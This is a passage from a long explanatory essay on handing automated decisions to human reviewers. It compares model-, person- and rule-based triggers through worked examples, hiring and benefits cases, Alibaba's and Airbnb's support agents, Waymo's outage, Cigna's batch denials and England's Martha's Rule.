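D.K.'s lawyers filed the complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission on 19 March 2025. Public Justice, one of the organisations behind the complaint, lists no outcome on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, and there were no public reports of a ruling or settlement as of early December 2026.

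D.K.'s colleagues already knew that she was Deaf, so she had little left to disclose. But the complaint says she was afraid to ask Intuit to waive the video interview altogether, which it had never offered to do, because asking might hurt her chances. In the model, s was small but r × L was not. A year earlier, she had warned the head of Intuit's accessibility team that the platform might exclude disabled applicants. If Intuit had responded with a rule that offered every applicant an alternative, she wouldn't have had to ask for special treatment.

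Keeping quiet doesn't always protect an applicant either. In October 2026 the ACLU asked California's civil rights agency to investigate Emotify, a hiring test sold by Criteria Corporation that asks people to interpret facial expressions. The ACLU argues that the test closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism and is likely to reveal information about a disability. If so, an autistic applicant who says nothing could be rejected because of her score without getting the chance to ask for an exception.

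### Telling a machine instead

All this assumes that the person would rather have a human handle the case. Someone with an embarrassing problem may prefer to type it into a chatbot, which won't look shocked or gossip with colleagues. Many of the biology students who would keep quiet feared an instructor's reaction. They might find it easier to ask for an extension if software could grant it without involving the instructor, but a handoff would expose them to the reaction they feared.

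But software doesn't remove that burden if a person can read the record later. The residents' survey was a web form that promised confidentiality, and 42% of those with a disability still held back information about accommodations. People may also feel ashamed even when nobody else is watching. An operator can at least say who will see what people type, and ask them before passing a conversation to a reviewer. The reviewer may only need to know that the person wants a later deadline.

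Danger to life is the hardest exception to the rule of asking first. A person at risk of suicide may deny it, out of shame or fear of what a human would do next, so a chatbot that asks directly can't rely on a "no". The student survey shows a general reluctance to disclose mental health concerns. Only 9% of students with any such concern said they would tell an instructor. The survey listed suicidal thoughts as an example of these concerns, but the figure isn't specific to them, and students might be more willing to tell a chatbot or a doctor.

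The earlier example of crisis rules shows how relying on the answer could miss people in danger. The broad rule flagged 800 people in danger and 9,990 who weren't. Suppose the chatbot asks each of them about suicidal thoughts, half of those in danger deny having any, and everyone else truthfully says no. If the chatbot drops every case that gets a "no", it eliminates all the false alarms but also misses 400 people in danger. The 400 it still flags are fewer than the 500 that the narrow rule found without asking anything.

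Of the 10,390 flagged people who say no, 400 are in danger, or about 3.8%. That is lower than the 7.4% among everyone the rule flagged, but about 38 times the rate in all conversations. The operator could connect people who say yes to a counsellor at once and keep offering help to those who say no. The right balance depends on how often people in danger deny it, which is assumed here to be 50%.

### What carries over to a bare request

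The 28.6% of residents who didn't ask can't be used to predict how many people would forgo a request that needs no explanation, such as pressing a button labeled "talk to a person". The residents had to tell an employer about a disability and sometimes supply documents. A customer who presses the button reveals only that she wants a human, and if many other customers press it too, others can infer little about her health.

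People can still fear a penalty for asking for a human when they don't have to disclose anything. D.K. was afraid to ask for an alternative to the video interview even though her disability was no secret, and any applicant might worry that a recruiter will think her difficult or bad with technology. Employers can reduce that fear by presenting the human and automated interviews as equal options at the start and hiding the choice from whoever makes the hiring decision. Some people will also not ask because it takes effort or because they don't know the option exists.

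The results on shame apply less clearly, because the surveys measured shame about receiving welfare, and choosing a human interviewer may not feel like receiving anything. Still, people may feel ashamed of needing help even if nobody knows why they need it.

An applicant who only asks for a human may also not get the help they need, because the interviewer won't know what to provide. D.K. would still have had a problem with a human interviewer if the call had no captions. Applicants can often state the need without naming the condition, however. Signal49 recommends that employers list options in the job posting, such as breaks, a quiet room or questions in advance, and let any candidate choose them without disclosing a disability. Captions could go on the same list, and a hearing applicant in a noisy flat might choose them too.

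## What happens once a human has the case

All three arguments for a handoff depend on the human doing better than the software. But the reviewer may have less information than the software, take over too late, have no time to read the file, or just follow the software's answer.

### Whether the human does better

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, put the same questions to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 people recruited online. The questions tested factual knowledge, science, reading long documents and detecting deception. On the 952 questions in the main test, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer from several people 49.9%.

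The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. A system that handed exactly those questions to the people would have scored about 78%. A system that chose between the model and the people based on their confidence scored 69.3%, barely better than the model alone, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

On the questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people were right 28.4% of the time, so handing 100 such questions to unaided people would have added about nine mistakes.

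These people were members of the public, and some of the questions were hard even for scientists. An official who routinely decides benefit claims should do better on them. But GPT-5-mini is far weaker than today's best models, which make fewer mistakes for anyone to correct.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in court decisions, describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted more accurately when they saw an algorithm's recommendations, but still significantly less accurately than the algorithm itself. The model's uncertainty alone is therefore a weak reason for a handoff. The reviewer also needs to have information the model lacks, or be able to find out or do something it can't.

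### Alibaba's customer service

Customer service workers can often do things the software can't. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, published in May 2026, reports what happened when workers took over chats from an AI agent on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the agent as it handled routine chats, and they also answered other customers themselves. Another 345 workers answered all their chats without the agent.

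Two algorithms monitored the agent's chats and could pass them to the supervising worker. One looked for requests beyond the agent's abilities, for example when a customer changed the subject. The other looked for customers' frustration or doubts about who was answering. Workers could also take over whenever they wanted.

The researchers compared 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that a worker in the other group had handled from the start.

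| How the chat reached a human | Share of chats | Duration | Customers who came back within 7 days | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm detected a technical limit | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm detected frustration | 8.6% | 50% longer | Up 6.0 points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker stepped in | 12.3% | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
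| It didn't | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

(The paper gives the changes in duration as 19.1%, 40.8%, 9.5% and −64.6%, but those are coefficients on a logarithmic scale. The table converts them to percentages.)

After technical handoffs, customers were as satisfied as if they had talked to a human throughout, and were no more likely to come back with the same problem, but their chats were longer.

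Handoffs after frustration went badly, which the researchers attribute to late timing and less effort from workers. The algorithm tended to detect frustration late in the chat, after several failed exchanges, whereas technical handoffs and workers' own interventions came much earlier. Workers who took over a frustrated customer's chat sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10 after other handoffs. An AI model that scored the transcripts rated these workers less active in asking questions and offering solutions, though no less empathetic. The researchers suggest that workers tried less hard because they thought the chat was beyond saving.

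But one fewer message is a small difference, and some customers may have given up before the worker could send it. Pay may also have mattered, because workers earned a quality bonus on the chats they handled themselves, but Alibaba paid for the agent's routine chats by volume. That gave workers little financial reason to spend longer on an angry customer.

The larger problem is that Alibaba randomised the workers but not the type of handoff. The researchers matched chats on the customer's first message, the kind of problem and the worker's record, among other things. But two customers can open with the same calm question even if one has a much harder problem. The "frustration" group contains only chats that went wrong, while the matched chats include many that went smoothly. Some of those frustrated customers would probably have been unhappy even if a human had handled the chat from the start,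 so the table may overstate the harm from a late handoff.

Neither the algorithms nor the workers picked out the chats that never reached a human. Customers came back no more often after these chats than after fully human ones, which suggests that the AI agent solved their problems about as well, but they rated them much lower. Weighting each fall in ratings by its share of chats shows that these chats account for about two-thirds of the total fall.

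Some of these customers may have wanted a human. The experiment can't show how many, because it had no separate category for customers who asked for one. Alibaba's system could have counted such a request as frustration, or a worker could have noticed it and stepped in. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well a handoff works when the affected person triggers it.

Supervising the agent also made workers switch away less often from the chats they handled themselves, and customers rated those chats 0.09 points higher. Those chats made up 94% of the total, so the average rating across all chats didn't fall. Letting software keep some cases can give reviewers more attention for the rest, as long as it doesn't send too many back at once.

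### When the requests arrive together

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo runs driverless taxis there. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a human to confirm that it is safe to go. (The human only confirms a choice, so this is narrower than a full handoff, but it still requires somebody to be free.)

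According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. But the power cut also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and staff fell behind. Waymo says the delays added to congestion in some places, and it eventually suspended the service.

City officials described the effects at a hearing on 2 March 2026. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo's cars also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Waymo said at the hearing that the surge had also slowed its emergency hotline, so officials trying to get cars moved had to wait too.

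Requests triggered by uncertainty tend to arrive together when they have a common cause. Suppose 1,000 cars each have a 10% chance of needing help in a given hour, for unrelated reasons. Staff can expect about 100 requests and will almost never get more than 130. But a power cut could trigger requests from every car in the area at once. A benefits office could have the same problem if employers adopted a new pay-slip format and the office's model flagged thousands of files as uncertain in one week.

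If A requests arrive each hour and staff can answer C, then whenever A is larger than C the backlog after t hours is

(A − C) × t.

With 1,500 requests an hour and capacity for 600, the backlog grows by 900 an hour. After three hours, 2,700 requests are waiting, and a new one at the back of the queue will wait four and a half hours. If arrivals then drop to 200 an hour, staff can reduce the backlog by only 400 an hour, so they need almost seven more hours to catch up. (These figures are invented. Waymo hasn't published how many requests it received, and it refused to tell the hearing how many remote staff it has for each car.)

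The real delays could be worse than this calculation suggests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some of the stalled cars were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first. A first-come, first-served queue would not prioritize those cars. Smith also speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may have lengthened the delays, or that the cars may have rejected the advice they received.

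Waymo has responded partly by trying to reduce the number of requests. It is giving its cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told the hearing that it had created a system for prioritising problems. Fewer requests mean a shorter queue, but also fewer human checks in conditions that are unusual for the software.

An operator could instead cap the number of handoffs and send reviewers only the least certain cases. This keeps the queue short, but when many cases are uncertain, the model decides some that it would normally hand off. The operator could also let cases wait, but this is acceptable only if waiting does little harm. A family can keep its food card while its file waits for review, but a car stopped in a traffic lane is already causing trouble. Smith argues that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't,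 may not deserve to be classed as highly automated.

### Approving without looking

A reviewer with too many cases can also clear them without reading them. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged them because the treatment didn't match a list of accepted diagnoses, and the doctors could sign off refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

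Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system speeds up payment for routine, low-cost procedures and doesn't deny anyone care, because the check comes after treatment. That answers the charge that the system kept patients from treatment, but a patient could still face a bill that no doctor had properly considered. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time, while even one minute each would take 5,000 hours.

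Every one of those refusals officially had a human reviewer. Ben Green, who worked on the experiment on algorithmic advice, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) summarises Green's argument that many of these policies rely on people to do things that experiments suggest they can't do reliably. Green also warns that human oversight can give false reassurance about a flawed system, since an agency can defend the system by pointing to the person who signs off its decisions.

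Green's first criticism applies even to diligent reviewers. If a reviewer reads every file and still can't tell the model's mistakes from its correct answers, more time won't help. But in the Cigna case, as ProPublica described it, doctors might have found mistakes if they had opened the files. An operator therefore has to find out whether its reviewers lack time or ability. It could give some of them unlimited time to review files with known errors, and count how many errors they catch.

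Some of the laws described earlier set standards for the review itself, and Colorado's are the strictest. California's SB 1120 requires clinicians to consider a patient's own circumstances, which they could hardly do in 1.2 seconds.

Once the delayed duties in the EU's AI Act apply, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to override it and to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. They don't have to show that they stayed aware of it in a particular case.

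In the UK, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form their own view. Its September 2026 report says that the mere presence of a human "is not enough to constitute meaningful human involvement or intervention". Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their view in the time they have. The committee's report only makes recommendations. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline for the government's response has passed without any commitments.

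An inspector can check training records and override buttons much more easily than they can tell whether a reviewer thought independently. A very short time per case is a useful warning sign, since nobody can properly review a case in 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer who takes ten minutes may spend them looking for reasons to agree with the software.

### What to show the reviewer

What reviewers see affects whether they agree with the software. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested two pieces of information an operator could reveal or hide: that the model had abstained and what it would have answered.

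In one study, 198 people judged whether photographs from automatic cameras in Tanzania's Serengeti showed an animal. The model had abstained on all 80 photographs, but the participants didn't know that. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both the note and the prediction.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
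|---|---|---|
| Told that the model had deferred | 61.9% right | About 59% right |
| Not told | 58.4% right | About 56% right |

(The figures for the right-hand column come from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report.)

People did best when they were told that the model had abstained but not what it would have answered. Bondi and colleagues think people may have concentrated harder because the note suggested that the photograph was difficult. The researchers didn't measure how long people looked, so this is a guess.

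Seeing only the model's prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. Without any message, people already agreed with the model on about 70% of the photographs it got right, which left little room for improvement. They agreed on only 45% of those it got wrong, so a wrong prediction could mislead more people.

These two figures show how good a model has to be before its prediction is worth showing. If it is right on a share p of the cases it hands off, showing the prediction helps only when

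5.1 × p > 8.7 × (1 − p),

which means that p must be above about 63%. The experiment used a set on which the model was right exactly half the time. Among all the photographs it would have deferred in a larger test set, it was right 57.7% of the time, so showing the prediction would still have done slight harm. Handed-off cases are the ones on which a model is least reliable, and that makes its answer a poor guide for the reviewer.

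Bondi and colleagues doubt that the exact pattern will hold for other tasks or for experts. Two specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew the model had deferred, but the other effects differed. Xu and colleagues found that people can gain from seeing more than one answer. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, and accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. That is about as accurate as the model alone, and most of the gain came from people adopting its correct suggestions. Where the model was wrong, people didn't improve significantly.

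Experts follow advice too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology specialists made an estimate on their own, then another after seeing an AI's estimate. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, they averaged 0.51. Moving halfway toward the AI's estimate is sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the expert and makes different mistakes, but not if it handed over the case because its estimate was little better than a guess.

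Showing reviewers the evidence may be safer than showing them the AI's answer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people who checked facts in AI-written text. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation, and their trust was more appropriate when they saw only search results and evidence. In a benefits case, this would mean giving the reviewer the pay slip and the vehicle record but not the AI's verdict that the family is ineligible.

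Showing people the model's answer sometimes works better than hiding it, however. *Should I stay or should I show?* used records of people judging whether emails were fraudulent and naming objects in blurred photographs. Accuracy on emails was 79% without the model's help and 76% when people always saw its answer. On photographs, accuracy rose from 77% to 85% when people saw the model's short list of likely answers. These people decided every case, including the ones where the model was confident, so its help was probably better than it would be on handed-off cases alone.

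The researchers then trained a policy to predict when help would improve the human's decision. On the recorded email decisions, it reached about 81% by showing help on the roughly 30% of emails with the highest predicted benefit. A policy based on the model's uncertainty did worse, because a hard case isn't necessarily one where the model's answer helps.

In two new experiments with 545 people, the researchers compared this policy with letting people choose when to see the model's help. The policy did better on photographs, at 80% against 77%, but the two did not differ significantly on emails. People followed the model's advice on emails 96% of the time when they had asked for it, and 85% of the time when the policy showed it to them. The advice was usually right, so they would have done better to follow it more often.

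Colorado's ban on AI assistance during a review takes this choice away from the operator. The email records support the ban, but the photograph records suggest it could make some reviews less accurate. An operator elsewhere could run its own test by giving two groups of reviewers the same past cases and showing the model's answers to only one group.

### Reviewers who get tired

Even with the right information, a reviewer may judge the hundredth file of the day less accurately than the tenth. Most versions of learning to defer treat the human's chance of being right on a given case as fixed. Two methods from 2026 let that chance change over time.

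The first, called FALCON, comes from Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. It assumes that reviewers warm up and then tire. If n is the number of cases a reviewer has handled in the session, accuracy over the first a cases is

start + (peak − start) × (n/a)²,

and after that it is

floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − b))),

where b is the point halfway down the decline and k sets how steep the decline is. With one set of values from the paper and a session of 200 cases, a reviewer starts at 90%, peaks at almost 100% after 10 cases, and falls to 98% after 50, 85% after 75 and 72% after 100. If the model has an 80% chance of being right about a file, it is better to send that file to the reviewer after 50 cases but keep it after 100.

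Each handoff also tires the reviewer a little. If a system sends 75 fairly easy files in the morning, the reviewer will be less accurate when the hard ones arrive. FALCON therefore keeps count of the reviewer's cases and learns, by trial and error over many simulated sessions, which files are worth the reviewer's attention. The operator sets upper and lower limits on the number of handoffs, and training penalises the system for going outside them.

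In tests on four image datasets, FALCON beat the older methods. On photographs in 100 classes, its accuracy, averaged across all levels of coverage, was 74.0%, compared with 71.0% for the next best method. On slides of colon tissue, the figures were 84.1% and 83.2%. FALCON also did best with a simulated reviewer that Zhang and colleagues based on real radiologists, whose rate of finding abnormalities on mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings.

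But each test used a simulated human that followed the kind of curve FALCON assumes. The simulation also assumed that every file is equally tiring and that nobody recovers during a session. Real reviewers take breaks, and a difficult appeal tires them more than a missing signature does.

The second method learns how a reviewer's accuracy usually changes instead of assuming a particular curve. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) trained a system to do this from sequences of decisions, and then to adjust to whether recent decisions were right. They cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients' mammograms in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. A fixed curve of steady decline would be wrong for a reviewer who improves after lunch.

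Mou and colleagues tested their system by replaying the answers three real people had given while labelling photographs. It was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points more accurate than a system that ignored time, although the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern. In simulations of the same three people, withholding all feedback about recent decisions lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when a reviewer had an unexpected lapse.

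That feedback is hard to get outside an experiment. A benefits office might not learn that a tired reviewer made a mistake until an appeal succeeds months later. The system also gets data on a reviewer's accuracy only from the cases it hands off. If it stops sending files to someone who seems tired, it can't detect when that person has recovered unless it still sends them an occasional file. Mou and colleagues also warn that employers could use these records to monitor individual workers.

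When a reviewer is tired, both methods leave more cases to the model. An operator can do that only when the model's score triggered the handoff. A person who has asked for a human under Colorado's law, or whose treatment a clinician must review under SB 1120, is entitled to human review even when the staff are tired. For those cases, the operator needs to find another reviewer or let the case wait until morning.

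## Comparing and combining the three triggers on one caseload

Reviewers' time is limited, so an operator needs to know which trigger lets reviewers correct the most mistakes in that time. Nobody has measured all three on the same cases, but an example with purely illustrative inputs shows what the answer depends on.

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions about a benefit and refuses 2,000 people. It is wrong about 500 of them. To keep things simple, all 8,000 approvals are right. The 500 wrong refusals have two causes:

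- 300 are *file errors*, which leave a trace in the record that the model could doubt, such as a smudged pay slip that it misread.
- 200 are *missing-fact errors*, where the record looks complete but leaves out something that matters, such as who really owns a car.

Reviewers who have only the file fix 80% of the file errors they receive and 10% of the missing-fact errors. If the person supplies the missing facts, reviewers fix 80% of both kinds of error. For now, they never overturn a correct decision.

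### What each trigger fixes

If the model triggers the handoff, reviewers get the 1,000 decisions with the lowest confidence. These include 240 file errors and 20 missing-fact errors. Reviewers fix 80% of the file errors and 10% of the missing-fact errors, for a total of 192 + 2 = 194.

If people have to ask for human review, 12% of those wrongly refused (close to the appeal rate in Medicare Advantage) and 4% of those rightly refused do so. Each group makes 60 requests. The people who ask explain what the record got wrong, so reviewers correct 48 of the 60 wrongful refusals they review, or 80%.

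If a rule sends every refusal to a reviewer, reviewers see all 500 errors and fix 260 of them (300 × 0.8 + 200 × 0.1).

| | Model | Person | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 1,000 | 120 | 2,000 |
| Catch rate | 52% | 12% | 100% |
| Wrong refusals fixed | 194 | 48 | 260 |
| Wrong refusals left | 306 | 452 | 240 |
| Fixes per 100 reviews | 19 | 40 | 13 |

The rule sends every wrong refusal to a reviewer, but nearly half of them still stand after review because, when a file describes the wrong car, the reviewer relies on the same wrong information the model used. Requests make the best use of reviewers' time, but they leave more than nine in ten wrongly refused people without the benefit.

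Requests would fix as many errors as the model's trigger if 194 / (500 × 0.8) = 48.5% of the people wrongly refused asked for human review, and as many as the rule if 65% asked.

Choosing between the triggers requires a price for each review. The formula that Fanconi and van der Schaar use, which takes the expert to be always right, would credit the rule with fixing all 500 errors. Counting the errors that remain after review avoids this:

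total loss = wrong refusals left + c × reviews,

where c is the price of a review and a wrong refusal costs 1. The rule has the lowest total loss if a wrong refusal is as bad as more than about 15 reviews. Between 6 and 15, the model's trigger is best, and between 2.5 and 6, requests are. Below 2.5, none of the three is worth its reviews. For a family's food, the rule wins easily. For a disputed parking permit, it might not.

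### When the ranking changes

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Model fixes | Person fixes | Rule fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 194 | 48 | 260 |
| 70% of the wrongly refused ask | 194 | 280 | 260 |
| The model's scores are no better than chance | 26 | 48 | 260 |
| Only 50 of the 500 errors are file errors | 37 | 48 | 85 |
| Reviewers can handle only 500 cases | 97 | 48 | 65 |
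| Reviewers also overturn 10% of right decisions (fixes minus new errors) | 120 | 42 | 110 |

(With 500 reviews, the table assumes that errors are spread evenly through the model's 1,000 flagged cases, and that the office picks refusals at random under the rule.)

The model's trigger does worse than requests when its scores stop tracking errors or when few errors can be detected from the file. With 500 errors in total, the second condition is met when fewer than about 68 are file errors. Improving the model could be enough to cause this, because a better model would stop misreading pay slips but would still have no information about who owns the car.

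The rule depends heavily on the quality of review, because it exposes 1,500 correct refusals to a reviewer's mistakes. It does worse than the model's trigger once reviewers overturn more than about 9% of the correct decisions they see. It also loses its advantage when the office doesn't have enough reviewers. An operator who can review only 500 cases gets more from reviewing the 500 least certain cases than 500 refusals picked at random.

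### Inviting people to supply the missing facts

The rule's main weakness is that reviewers fix only 20 of the 200 missing-fact errors. Suppose the office writes to everyone it is about to refuse, lists the facts it relied on and asks what is wrong or missing. If the people affected by half of the 200 errors reply, reviewers still fix 240 file errors, along with 80 of the 100 missing-fact errors where the person replied and 10 of the 100 where the person didn't. The total is 330, which is 70 more than before from the same 2,000 reviews.

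If a share r of the 200 respond, the total is 260 + 140 × r. In the Pennsylvania food-aid experiment, about 30% of people called the number in their letter. At that rate, the rule would fix 302.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has tried something similar. In 2019 it began contacting some people who had challenged a benefit decision, to collect more evidence by phone or in writing. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* reports that officials changed 23% of challenged decisions on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, in January 2019 and 40% in December. There was no comparison group, so other changes that year may explain part of the rise. These claimants had also already challenged their decisions, so the figures don't show how many people would respond if they were contacted without having asked for a review.

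Interviews with 37 claimants for DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026) suggest why some people wouldn't challenge a decision. Of those who hadn't challenged theirs, several were too worn out to go on or thought a challenge would change nothing, and some couldn't remember the letter saying they could. Claimants suggested enclosing the challenge form with every decision letter.

### Combining triggers

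An operator can combine two triggers. If the model hands off its 1,000 least certain cases and people can also ask for a review, reviewers fix about 219 wrong refusals instead of 194. This takes at most 89 extra reviews, because some of the people who ask already have cases among those 1,000. The extra reviews fix at least 28 wrong refusals per 100, more than the model's handoffs do, because many of them correct missing-fact errors that the model was confident about.

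More elaborate designs let one trigger shape another. In the first, the model offers and the person chooses:

1. The model scores each decision before it takes effect.
2. If the score is below the threshold, the system holds the decision and offers the person a human review.
3. The person accepts, adding any facts the file lacks, or declines.
4. A reviewer decides the accepted cases, and the model's decision stands in the rest.

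If half of the people accept, reviewers handle 500 cases and fix 104 errors, far below the 194 they would fix without asking permission. If the operator treats silence as a yes, reviewers fix 201, only 7 more than with the model's trigger alone. Most of the errors the model flags are visible in the file anyway, and the people affected by the 180 confident missing-fact errors never get an offer. The design lets people decline to have a human read their file, but it does little to find missing facts.

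Offering everyone a human review avoids that problem. Before a refusal takes effect, the person sees the facts behind it and equally prominent options to accept the decision or have a human review it. The form asks for no reason, and because everyone gets the same offer, choosing a review reveals little about the person. Suppose 40% of the wrongly refused and 15% of the rightly refused choose a review. Reviewers then get 425 cases. They fix 104 errors if they only reread the file, but 160 if they first ask each person what the record got wrong. The review therefore works best when the reviewer asks this question and leaves the person free not to answer.

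A third design has a rule set the minimum, with the model adding cases:

1. The law or the operator lists decisions that always go to a reviewer, such as those that stop a payment someone already gets.
2. The model ranks all the other decisions by confidence.
3. Each day, the office adds the least certain of them until its reviewers have no more time.

Suppose 500 of the 2,000 refusals stop an existing payment and contain a quarter of each type of error. Reviewers fix 65 of these errors. If the model adds 500 cases that include 120 file errors and 10 missing-fact errors, reviewers fix another 97, for a total of 162. They would have fixed 194 if the model had chosen all 1,000 cases.

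The office loses those 32 fixes but gives more protection to people who would lose money they live on. If the model alone chose the cases, and flagged errors about existing payments as often as other errors, reviewers would fix about 49 of the errors about existing payments instead of 65. The minimum is therefore worthwhile if wrongly stopping a payment is at least three times as bad as wrongly refusing a new one. The minimum also still works if the model's scores go wrong.

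### Several triggers in English hospitals

English hospitals already run several triggers on the same patients, though without AI. Martha Mills, who was 13, died of sepsis in 2021 after hospital staff failed to act on her family's concerns. Under the scheme named after her, patients, families and staff can call a separate team for a rapid review if they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding. Hospitals also use a fixed rule, an early warning score that combines measurements such as heart rate and temperature and prompts a review when it crosses a set level. Staff also ask every patient how they feel at least once a day.

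NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) breaks down the calls since September 2024:

| Who called | Calls | Calls about a patient who was deteriorating |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |

Staff calls were the most likely to be right about deterioration, but families found more than twice as many deteriorating patients (2,814 compared with 1,153) because they made five times as many calls. An operator that ranked callers only by how often they were right would give too little weight to families. Many calls that did not find deterioration still uncovered something useful, such as a delayed test or a problem with medication.

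Requests also came for patients whom the score would not have flagged. According to NHS England's *Martha's Rule*, the early warning score would not have triggered a review in 82% of the deterioration calls between June 2025 and May 2026. Of those calls, 14% led to a transfer, for example to intensive care, and 55% to another change in treatment.

Nobody needs to call when the score prompts a review in time, so the data leave out the score's successes. We therefore can't conclude that the score misses 82% of deteriorating patients. NHS England says it didn't publish the figures to compare escalation tools.

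Like the invitation in the example, the daily question reaches people who would never have called otherwise. Between June 2025 and March 2026, it prompted 448 deterioration calls, 80% of which led to a transfer or another change in treatment. The figure was 71% for calls where staff had asked the question but something else prompted the call.

### Fewer offers but about as many handoffs

A chatbot can offer a customer a human agent without transferring them to one. Airbnb's customer support assistant used to have one model choose what to do and write the reply, so the reply could offer an agent when the model hadn't chosen to escalate. In 2026 the company tested a replacement in which one model decides whether to escalate and a smaller model, which can't offer a human on its own, writes the reply.

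*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised test with 1,328 users on the old system and 1,346 on the new one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that offered a human | 9.56% | 2.49% |
| Replies that sent a user to a human after the user asked | 5.60% | 3.08% |
| Actual handoffs to a human | 8.56% | 8.20% |

Both types of reply became significantly less common, while actual handoffs stayed roughly steady. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the new assistant wasn't preventing people from reaching a human when they needed one. Many of the old offers may have been unnecessary.

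The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The researchers give no margin of error for handoffs. If the rate is a share of users, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 2.5 percentage points to a rise of about 1.7. Even if the total held steady, the users who reached a human could have changed. Some who would have accepted an offer might not have thought to ask, while more persistent users took their place. When the researchers replayed old conversations, 13% of the offers that the new system dropped concerned check-in or access to the property, and they acknowledge that such problems can need a human even when a help article exists.

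The assistant is also part of a combined design. Separate safety models send dangerous conversations straight to a human, regardless of the main model's output, and identity checks always go to a human too. The user can ask for a human at any point. Afterwards, staff review flagged conversations and contact people whom the live system may have failed. By then the person has already borne the delay, so this review suits a lost booking better than a lost ration.

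### What random audits reveal

None of these designs measures how many errors got past every trigger, so the operator still needs random audits. Under the model's trigger, 9,000 decisions never reach a reviewer, and 240 of them are wrong. If the office audits a random 1,000 of the 9,000, it should find about 27 errors, from which it can estimate that about 170 to 350 of the 9,000 decisions are wrong.

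But auditors find 27 errors only if they establish the right answer in every case. Of the 240 errors that remain, 180 are missing-fact errors. Auditors who read only the file, and spot errors as often as the reviewers do, would find about 7. The office would then estimate that about 66 errors got through, when 240 did.

Food-aid audits in the US have this weakness. Under the federal regulation *Review of negative cases* (eCFR), an auditor counts a refusal as valid if documents in the household's record support the reason given. If the record doesn't settle the matter, the auditor may contact the household but doesn't have to. An auditor could therefore count a refusal as valid when it was based on somebody else's car, if the record convincingly showed that the car belonged to the household.

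Those audits also show why an operator has to define "error" carefully. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* puts the national error rate for refusals, suspensions and terminations at 44.5% in the 2023 fiscal year, but the decision was inaccurate in only 17% of cases. The rest of the rate comes from faults such as late or unclear notices, which can stop someone from appealing but don't make the refusal wrong. The following year, USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) reported state rates from 7% in South Dakota to 82% in Georgia. Those rates also include procedural faults, so they don't show how often either state made the wrong decision.

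An office can find more errors per audit by concentrating on refusals. If 500 of the model's 1,000 handoffs were refusals, the other 1,500 refusals would contain all 240 remaining errors, and the office would need only about 170 audits to find 27. It should still audit some approvals to test the assumption that they are all correct. Audits also give the operator correct answers for cases where the model was confident, which the operator needs to check whether the threshold is in the right place.

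### The trial nobody has run

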